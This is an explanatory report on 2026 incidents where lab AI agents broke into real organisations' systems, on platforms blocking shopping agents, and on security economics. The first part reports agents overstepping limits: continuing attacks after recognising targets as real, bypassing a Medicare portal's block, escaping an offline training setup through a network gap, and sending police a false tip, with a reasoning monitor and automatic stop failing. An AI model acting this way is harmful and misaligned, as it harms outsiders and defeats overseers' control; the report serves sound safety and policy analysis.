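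On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many projects could not restart until engineers had moved them to more isolated systems. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure beyond the roughly 20% extra computing needed for monitoring. Astra still came out in September, so it was probably delayed by a few weeks.

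### Anthropic searches its records

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found signs of trouble the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. In three incidents, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they were not. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the break-ins.

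The first search missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that it had found no other case as serious. That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the first search had also relied on an AI agent.

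| Model | What it reached | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside organisations | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, including a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed harmful software it had published, and through one of them a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and continued |
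| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Six of the 141,006 runs in the first review ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A model that misbehaves this rarely can pass many tests, but a laboratory that ran a million such tests with the same faulty connection would expect about 43 break-ins.

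In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had been misinformed about its situation. By September it no longer believed this. It had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger hints hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well simulations predict behaviour on real systems.

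These experiments strengthen the case for cutting the connection. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A sealed network works even when both the model and the monitor are wrong. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

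Anthropic's public position shifted during August. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then, so the pause had probably begun before the Axios story. Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for its partners. Tests now run without internet access by default, partners check the isolation before each one, and the instructions list what the model may attack.

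Some of the disruption to Anthropic's research came earlier and had other causes. The drive that moved 150 product engineers to security work began in April, before Anthropic knew of any of these incidents. That month the company also began a roughly month-long freeze on changes to its training tasks, and it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating.

Other testers had similar trouble. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company's configuration mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose. The institute recorded 19 unapproved actions in its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights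 AI scaling risks* (2026) reported. Two of the 19 were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Trouble on ordinary tasks

All these cases came from hacking tests, so the labs could have isolated those tests and kept live internet access for everything else. In September it became clear that agents doing ordinary research could also break rules.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking up Australia's public spending on medicines for an internal test. When Medicare's statistics portal for researchers refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

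OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI spotted the activity in August but told the government only on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. OpenAI said it needed the time to check the facts. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will examine why.

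By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That total includes cases in which models had used the internet in unintended ways, so it is not a count of break-ins. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and considered Hugging Face the most severe case so far.

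OpenAI had meanwhile begun training on stored pages, but an agent got around that restriction too. On 20 September an unreleased model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI will not resume training that model.

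OpenAI then paused training of all its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents attack its research environment. The environment still had a few outside connections, for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that provided one, Business Standard reported. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie.

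The lost training time probably cost more than the testing. At $5 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI spent at the same rate and a tenth of its capacity stood idle for 11 days, it would have wasted about $54 million. The real figure could be much lower, because a company can switch idle chips to serving customers.

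### The October decisions

On 9 October Anthropic reported more incidents, most of them during ordinary tasks. Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation after the public tool failed. An unreleased model submitted a real government form when it was supposed to fill in a practice copy. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, more than two months later, and the department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

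Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but it responded with a broader restriction. It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, as ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking tools stopped every reported case, but those tests are weak evidence that the tools would stop new kinds of cases. The restriction covers only evaluations, so it would not have applied to one of the incidents, in which a researcher was using Mythos 5 for company work.

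OpenAI announced its own policy on 23 October. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it said it had replaced live access with an "offline world" of stored pages for all its most advanced models during training. The model that escaped on 20 September was already in that offline world, so OpenAI had made the change weeks before announcing it. The policy covers training and most evaluations. Engadget noted that OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards justify wider access, without specifying what those would be.

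### What offline training gives up

OpenAI says its models do not need the live internet for training. With stored pages, an agent can learn to search, compare products and fill in forms. In the bicycle light errand, it could practise finding the cheapest light, but not learn how a particular shop's checkout responds to a new order unless someone had built a working copy of it. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that nobody yet knows how well this works compared with training on the live web.

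Offline tasks can also make agents more likely to try to escape, because a stored copy of the web has more dead ends than the real one. The model that got out on 20 September did so after its search tool failed to help, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the Hugging Face breach were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that a task can be solved before they set it. OpenAI is training its models to stop, or ask for clarification, when a task is broken or impossible.

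Complete isolation would be a far greater burden. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research groups would essentially have to work inside the data centres, and he wasn't sure the security benefits would justify such a large burden on a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer explained on X that thousands of researchers constantly create and change test environments, and that training runs need various outside tools. OpenAI therefore keeps some connections and tries to control them, but a mistake in their settings can still let an agent out.

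Testing offline could also shift some risk to customers. If an agent has only seen stored pages, its developer may not learn how it behaves on live ones until customers are using it. OpenAI's policy covers only "most evaluation", so it allows some exceptions.

### Why customers' agents still browse

OpenAI launched its browsing agent Dots two days before it resumed training its most advanced models. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says research carries different risks because internal models may not yet have learned to behave as intended and testers deliberately put them in difficult conditions.

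After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic calculated that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells, would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. Laboratories leave such protections off in hacking tests to measure what the underlying model can do.

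The explanation is weaker for everyday browsing. The Medicare agent was looking up public statistics, a task of the kind customers give to Dots. If customer safeguards are good enough for the live web, a laboratory could switch them on for its browsing tests and keep internet access. Anthropic's condition for restoring access suggests that it does not yet trust its safeguards enough to do this with models under test. Customers also run many more tasks than researchers do, so even a hundredfold reduction in risk per task may leave many incidents.

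Revenue probably explains part of the difference between how the companies treat their own research agents and their customers' agents. A laboratory can use stored pages instead of the live web, though this slows the research and makes it somewhat less realistic. Customers need the live web for tasks such as shopping and would have little reason to pay for an agent without it. Anthropic's August rules for testing partners exempt customers whose models have the usual safeguards.

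Who is harmed also matters. When a research agent breaks into a system, the victim is an outsider who never agreed to the risk, and the laboratory can't point to a customer who gave the order. When a product goes wrong, the person harmed is often a user who accepted terms limiting the developer's liability. But a customer's agent could also get around a website's block, as the Medicare agent did, and the website's owner would not have agreed to the risk either.

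### Safety, law or politics

The dates suggest the first stops were mainly safety decisions. Anthropic halted its hacking tests four days before it told the affected organisations and a week before it told the public, so it was not yet under pressure over these incidents. An unnamed source told Axios that the Hugging Face breach had started a broader shift in how the laboratories think about building larger models safely. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in a post that day it named the breach and Astra's hacking ability as the two developments that had made the work urgent.

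Legal exposure grew later. Australia's taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime, and by October OpenAI had more than 100 outstanding notices that could lead to further complaints. Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October, less than three weeks after it restricted its evaluations, so it had a financial reason to avoid another incident. No public evidence shows that either concern was the deciding reason for the restrictions.

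Political pressure fits the timing less well. American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August, after the first stops. On 9 October the Trump administration began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, but it announced this after Anthropic had reported its incidents to the government that day, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The requirement covers disclosure, not offline training. It may have encouraged OpenAI to publicise its policy two weeks later, but OpenAI had already moved its training to stored pages.

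Legal and political pressure therefore probably did more to widen and publicise the restrictions than to start them. But neither company acted on safety grounds until an outsider had been harmed. OpenAI's staff had seen unauthorised internet access in May, but the tests continued until agents had broken into another company. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, when the earliest of its own incidents was already six months old.

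## Do platforms shut out other companies' AI agents for security or for business reasons?

Platform owners that block other companies' AI agents usually cite security, but many would also lose money if agents replaced human visitors. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity offers the most evidence for distinguishing security motives from business ones, because the companies have argued about them in public and in court for more than a year.

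### Amazon's complaint about Comet

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer's letter written for Amazon, traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own. This could make returns difficult, and Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon found Perplexity's Comet browser shopping in customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

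Kaba argued that Comet put customers' data at risk. Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and researchers had shown that attackers could trick the browser into stealing data. Because Comet disguised itself, Amazon could not manage that risk. Kaba also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it did not offer to add an item to a delivery the customer was already expecting.

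Amazon's security argument had substance. An agent that reads product reviews while logged in to a customer's account is exposed to instructions planted in them, and in 2025 such attacks worked far more often than they do now. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that the later class action over users' browsing histories accuses Comet of sending Perplexity the full address of every page visited, even when users were not using the assistant. No court has ruled on that claim. But Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify its agent and accept Amazon's decision on whether to allow it, which would have let Amazon shut out even a secure agent.

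Perplexity replied that easier shopping should bring Amazon more sales, and that Amazon cared more about "serving you ads, sponsored results, and influencing your purchasing decisions with upsells" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity added that customers' login details stayed on their own devices. It also had a commercial reason to say this, since Comet is worth less if it cannot shop at the largest online store.

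In a public statement, Amazon compared Comet to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's consent before taking orders for it. The comparison fits an agent that is a separate business between the shop and the customer much better than one that is a tool the customer uses in her own account. The court decided the appeal based on which kind of agent Comet was.

### Who entered Amazon's computers?

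Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. She considered the question close, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban aimed to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

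On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Its reasoning depended on which computers communicate with Amazon's servers. When a user asks Comet to find a bicycle light on Amazon, the browser on her computer fetches a page, and the assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click, and her browser carries it out. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

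The court therefore held that the user accessed Amazon and that the assistant was her tool. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges read "access" in the law as entering a computer system and "whoever" as a person. They found the case different from an earlier one Amazon had relied on, in which a company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals, since the law carries criminal penalties.

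The court also weighed the harm to each side. It was unconvinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns and found only weak, abstract evidence that the assistant might choose a worse price or product. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). This is the nearest any court has come to judging Amazon's security case. But the judges were deciding whether Amazon had proved enough for an emergency order, so they did not find that its concern was insincere or that Comet was safe.

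The court limited its decision to the two hacking laws and this particular agent. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, and the court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs). McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result but thought Perplexity might still lose on other grounds. In a comment on the same post, blog owner Eric Goldman asked what the decision means for users, since Amazon might sue them instead if they are the ones who access its site.

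A court might also rule differently on an agent with a different design. Dots and Meta's Muse browse from computers in the cloud, so their developers' machines may contact the shop directly. That design protects the user's computer, but after this decision it may give the developer less protection in court.

### From hacking law to contract

In August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

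On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August decision depended on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so the outcome could change if the phone version works differently.

Meanwhile Amazon had acted against a much larger company, Meta. Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can browse and buy, in the United States on 8 September. Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. Amazon said that Meta had given no notice, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon blocca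 Muse, l’agente IA di Meta* reports that Muse also asks the user to confirm purchases and that a second agent checks outgoing traffic. These safeguards address the risk to passwords, but not Amazon's claim that it may choose whom it deals with.

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. These companies protect their agents in different ways, so if Amazon refuses them all, the quality of the protection is probably not the deciding factor. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer.

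### What an agent costs a shop or a website

Amazon's advertising sales should reach nearly $84 billion in 2026, much of it from merchants who pay to appear higher in its search results, according to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*. An agent that goes straight to the right product may skip those listings.

Suppose a shop earns a $6 commission on a $40 bicycle light and another $3, on average, from the sponsored listings a buyer sees before buying it. An order placed by an agent brings in only the $6. If the shop blocks the agent and the customer comes back to order the light herself, it earns $9, but if she buys elsewhere it earns nothing. Blocking therefore earns more only if over two-thirds of these customers come back. Only a well-known shop that people visit by habit can hope for that.

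American retailers roughly fit this pattern. Amazon blocks outside agents, and eBay and Kohl's have restricted them to varying degrees. Shopify, whose merchants are mostly small, agreed in September to let Muse complete purchases through its payment service, and Best Buy and Walmart have also welcomed agents. Walmart sells advertising too, so the advertising motive does not explain every retailer's choice. A shop that admits agents may also win customers from one that doesn't.

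Agents are a bigger problem for a website that sells nothing and relies on advertising. If an agent reads the site's review of bicycle lights and reports the conclusion to the user, the site pays to serve the page but earns nothing from its ads, even if the agent is perfectly secure. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Cloudflare, which protects and delivers other companies' websites, changed its default settings on 15 September 2026. Unless the owner chooses otherwise, new sites now block agents, but not search engines, on pages that show ads. This default is a commercial rule, because whether a page shows ads doesn't affect how dangerous an agent is.

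Banks have a much stronger security reason to block agents than online stores do. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October that some agents move money by using customers' shared passwords and reading the screen, which he called "not secure". The bank blocks those methods where it can. A wrong transfer costs far more than a wrong grocery order, and a bank doesn't lose ad revenue from sponsored listings when an agent makes the transfer.

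Some blocks are unintentional. Walmart's checks that visitors are human have stopped Muse, even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, and Zillow's anti-scraping defences sometimes block agents that it allows. So when an agent fails at a shop, its user can't tell whether the shop meant to block it.

### Does the platform's own agent get in?

One test of a platform's motive is whether its own agent has the access it refuses to others. Amazon offers Alexa for Shopping in its store, and its Buy for Me feature buys from other companies' websites. Amazon says that Buy for Me operates openly and that brands can opt out, which is consistent with what it demands of Meta and Perplexity. But shoppers on Amazon can use only agents that Amazon made.

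The same test counts against Meta on WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to ban companies whose main product there is a general-purpose AI assistant, effective 15 January 2026. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer questions about orders, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave, while Meta's own assistant stayed. Meta said the service was meant for businesses talking to their customers and the chatbots were straining its systems.

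European competition authorities were not persuaded. Italy's authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban, and in February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the policy broke competition law.

A platform's preference for its own agent does not prove a business motive, because the platform can inspect that agent and is responsible for its mistakes. This matters most when an assistant needs deep access to a device. In January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the Android features that its own Gemini assistant uses. Google warned that more rules could harm users' privacy and security. Its concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps is riskier than one that compares prices. But the concern also applies to Gemini, and a fair rule would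 set the same security conditions for Gemini and its rivals.

Chinese companies had already clashed over a similar assistant. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released its Doubao assistant on a phone made with ZTE. The assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps. Within days users reported that WeChat had logged them out, and payment and shopping apps imposed limits too. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that existing security checks might have been responsible. ByteDance switched off the assistant's use of WeChat and restricted it in financial apps. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to its shopping service Taobao and the payment service Alipay.

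The Chinese platforms probably had both security and business motives. A person who lets an assistant into WeChat also exposes messages from friends who never agreed to it, and a payment app has good reason to block software that moves money. Alibaba's launch of its own shopping agent shows that it objected less to shopping agents in general than to another company's agent, though Alibaba could build safeguards into its own agent that it couldn't add to ByteDance's.

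### Is access for sale?

If a platform will admit an agent for a fee, its objection was probably not mainly about security, since payment does not make an agent safer. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee. Charging them can be a fair way to address the strain Meta said they put on its systems. But the offer also means that a complete ban was never necessary, and a high enough fee would keep rivals out just as well.

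Price also matters in a dispute over OpenClaw, a free AI agent. In February 2026 Google cut off subscribers, some paying about $250 a month, who had connected OpenClaw to their AI subscriptions through a login meant for Google's own programming tool. Google's complaint was that the extra load degraded the service for others, though OpenClaw's many exposed installations would have been a good security reason. Users could still run the agent on Google's models by paying for each token.

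One heavy agent user can cost more than a flat subscription brings in. Anthropic made a similar change in April, when it stopped letting ordinary Claude subscriptions cover OpenClaw. Both companies were recovering costs, a business reason that does not require excluding a competitor. But the changes favoured their own agents, which subscriptions still covered.

### Would a narrower limit do?

A platform can often restrict a dangerous action without banning the agent. In May 2025, Salesforce, which owns Slack, changed Slack's terms so that outside apps can search a customer's messages live but may no longer keep long-term copies or indexes of them or use them to train language models. This improves security because each copy is another target for thieves. It also hurt companies such as Glean, which sells a search tool that indexes a customer's apps together, while Salesforce sells search and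 agents of its own. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, announced a register and a gateway in 2025 through which customers can manage outside agents. These let customers see and limit what each agent does, but they also make Workday the gatekeeper.

LinkedIn sets a broader limit. Its user agreement forbids bots and other unauthorised automated methods of using the site, including to send messages or add contacts. LinkedIn needs some rule like this to control spam and fake profiles, but the rule also covers a careful agent that helps one person apply for jobs, and LinkedIn sells a recruiting agent of its own. Courts can enforce such terms. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that copied LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won a ruling that collecting public data did not violate the hacking law, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case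 ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity also alleges a breach of terms.

eBay's user agreement names agents that buy on a user's behalf, including any that place orders without human review, and bans them unless eBay gives permission. An agent's mistaken bid can leave a seller with a cancelled sale, so eBay has reason to insist on human review. But it could require that review without also requiring its own permission, which lets it choose among agent developers.

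Shops can set finer limits on agents, as Shopify does. Its checkout tools let an agent fill in the details and, once the buyer confirms, submit the order. They return control to the buyer when she has to prove her identity. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard file in which any website could publish such rules. A site could let agents post up to ten times an hour, require human confirmation before some actions, or direct agents to a separate interface built for software. It could then concentrate on blocking agents that break its rules.

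The weakness is that compliance is voluntary. Large search engines obey robots.txt, the older file of this kind, but many web scrapers ignore it. Marro and colleagues accept that sites funded by advertising may not want the new file, but expect more interest from shops, booking services and research archives, which benefit when an agent finishes its task.

Perplexity weakened its case here by keeping Comet unrecognisable, because a shop can apply a narrow limit only to an agent it can recognise. Perplexity had some reason to fear that Amazon would block an agent that identified itself, and Amazon has not publicly offered outside agents limited access, such as letting them compare products but leaving payment to the customer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in late 2025 that he expected to work with outside agents eventually, so Amazon may be waiting until it can set the terms.

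### Three ways to assign control

Economists can ask a different question, which is what each rule for access would lead the companies to build. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study a user, an agent's developer and a platform, and compare three regimes:

- platform control, in which the platform may refuse any agent;
- user control, in which a user may send any agent into her own account;
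- certified delegation, in which the platform must accept agents that meet a safety standard and may refuse the rest.

Each party first spends money or effort that it cannot recover. The user sets up tasks, the developer adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform builds security and other infrastructure. The three then bargain over the value they have created together. The model divides it by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join. The developer receives

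(2*V* + *v*(user, developer) + *v*(developer, platform) − 2*v*(user, platform)) / 6,

where *V* is the value that all three create together, after subtracting the cost of security and privacy risks, and each *v* is what that pair could create without the third party.

Suppose *V* is 12, the user and platform could create 6 without the developer, and the developer and platform could create 3 without the user. Under platform control, the user and developer can create nothing without the platform, because it can block the agent. The developer then gets 2.5, the user 4 and the platform 5.5. Under user control, suppose the user and developer could create 3 without the platform's cooperation. The developer then gets 3, and the user and platform get 4.5 each. The power to block the agent therefore gives the platform 1 more, and leaves the user and developer with 0.5 less each.

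Under platform control, users and developers expect to lose part of the value in bargaining, so they invest too little. A developer that would have to spend months adapting its agent to Amazon may not bother if Amazon can shut it out afterwards. User control reduces this problem, but developers still invest too little in safety. They pay the full cost of reducing risk and get only a third of the benefit, while the rest goes to the user and the platform.

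Certified delegation is meant to deal with both problems. An agent gets protected access only if it meets verifiable requirements, such as acting with the user's permission, keeping logs, limiting the data it collects and stopping when the user withdraws consent. Zhang and Xu calculated the results for one set of assumed values.

| Regime | Developer's investment | Total welfare | Loss compared with the best possible outcome |
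|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 1.89 | 10.90 | None |
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

User control does only slightly better than platform control here, and which one ranks higher depends on the assumptions. Zhang and Xu raised the risk, assumed that developers would put only 15% of their effort into safety, and varied how much the agent and the platform each contribute. User control was better in 54% of the combinations and platform control in 46%. User control did best where the agent contributes a lot, as in shopping, and platform control did best where the platform's own systems matter more, as in a messaging service. Certified delegation beat both in 13 of 14 variations of the model.

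The paper applies its model to a dispute like Amazon's, assuming a market worth $50 billion a year, and finds that certification would add $2.8 billion a year compared with user control. Almost all of that comes from greater investment in agents. Only about $50 million comes from lower risk, because the assumed risk is small. These figures illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate any real market. Some of them also disagree with the paper's formulas. For example, the formula gives a risk cost of 0.0305 for the certified agent, but the results list 0.020.

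The model has larger gaps on the question of platforms' motives. Amazon has kept an agent out, but in the model the three parties always reach a deal, so a platform's veto only changes how they share the money. The model also omits advertising, so it cannot be used to tell whether a platform refuses an agent because the agent is dangerous or because it skips the sponsored listings. It treats the developer's work on safety and performance as a single investment, although a company can easily improve one and neglect the other. The best standard in the model is stricter than developers would meet voluntarily, so certification might need subsidies or other incentives to work.

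Much would depend on who issues the certificates. A platform knows its own systems best but could write the standard to keep out rivals. A government agency might be too slow to keep up with new agents and new attacks. When the platform sells a competing agent, as Amazon does, Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public supervision, with published standards and a right of appeal. The platform could still suspend a certified agent in an emergency, but it would have to record its reasons.

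## Does the market lead operators to spend enough on security?

A company that makes its AI agent safer pays the full cost, but part of the benefit goes to its users, to the websites the agent visits and to strangers whose messages are in the users' mailboxes. Economists call the costs that a company imposes on others externalities. They have studied externalities in computer security for about 25 years, and much of what they learned from banks and operating systems applies to AI agents.

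### Who could prevent a breach, and who pays for it

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that she was mistaken or lying, so it had a reason to protect its machines. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

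The countries probably differed in other ways too, but the spending figures are hard to explain if security is only a technical problem. They are also a reason not to judge a company's security by the size of its budget.

Anderson's *The Threat* argues that systems fail when one party guards them and another suffers the harm from their failure. With an AI agent, the developer is the guard. It trains the model, picks the safeguards and decides which sites the agent may open. The harm falls on the user, and also on people such as a friend whose private emails are in the user's mailbox. The user chose the agent and can stop using it, but the friend has no say.

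Users also have little reason to pay for security that protects other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack Amazon. Varian wanted network operators to pay for attacks that came from their networks. The operators could then press their customers to install protection or provide it to them. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to charge the developer, since users can't retrain the model.

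Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's example to explain what happens when buyers can't recognise quality. A market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer about $2,000 for a car of unknown quality. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000. A developer that spends heavily on security that buyers can't see is in the same position as the owner of a good car. Gray Swan's public tracker shows buyers part of a developer's security, but not how carefully the company stores its customers' access tokens.

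Independent evaluation can fail too. Anderson found that makers of security products who paid the evaluators had a reason to shop around for one that asked few questions. Certificates for AI agents would face the same problem if developers chose and paid the auditors.

### How much is enough?

Even a company that paid for every loss would not try to prevent every breach, because at some point another dollar of security saves less than a dollar. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of where that point lies, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains for managers. The company estimates the chance *v* of a breach and the loss *L* it would cause, so its expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers the chance to *s*(*z*, *v*). This reduces the expected loss by [*v* − *s*(*z*, *v*)]*L*, and the company should choose the *z* that maximizes this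 reduction minus *z*.

Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad classes of the function *s*, which gives the probability of a breach, the best level of security spending, *z*, is never more than about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the result to many more functions, though other researchers found cases in which it fails. The result depends on each extra dollar buying less protection than the one before.

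Suppose an AI developer faces a 25% chance this year of a breach that would cost it $100 million, and that spending *z* million dollars on security divides the chance by 1 + *z*. With no spending, the expected loss is $25 million. Spending $4 million cuts the chance to 5% and the expected loss to $5 million, for a total cost of $9 million. Spending $3 million or $5 million would cost slightly more in total, so the developer spends $4 million.

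Now suppose the same breach would also cost users and other outsiders $300 million. The total expected loss is then $100 million, and the best amount to spend for everyone combined is $9 million, which cuts the chance of a breach to 2.5%. The developer won't spend that much, because its own expected costs would rise from $9 million to $11.5 million. It stops at $4 million, which leaves the developer and outsiders $5 million worse off in total.

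The model takes a company's exposure as given. An AI operator chooses its exposure when it decides what the agent may reach.

### When better AI means less of it

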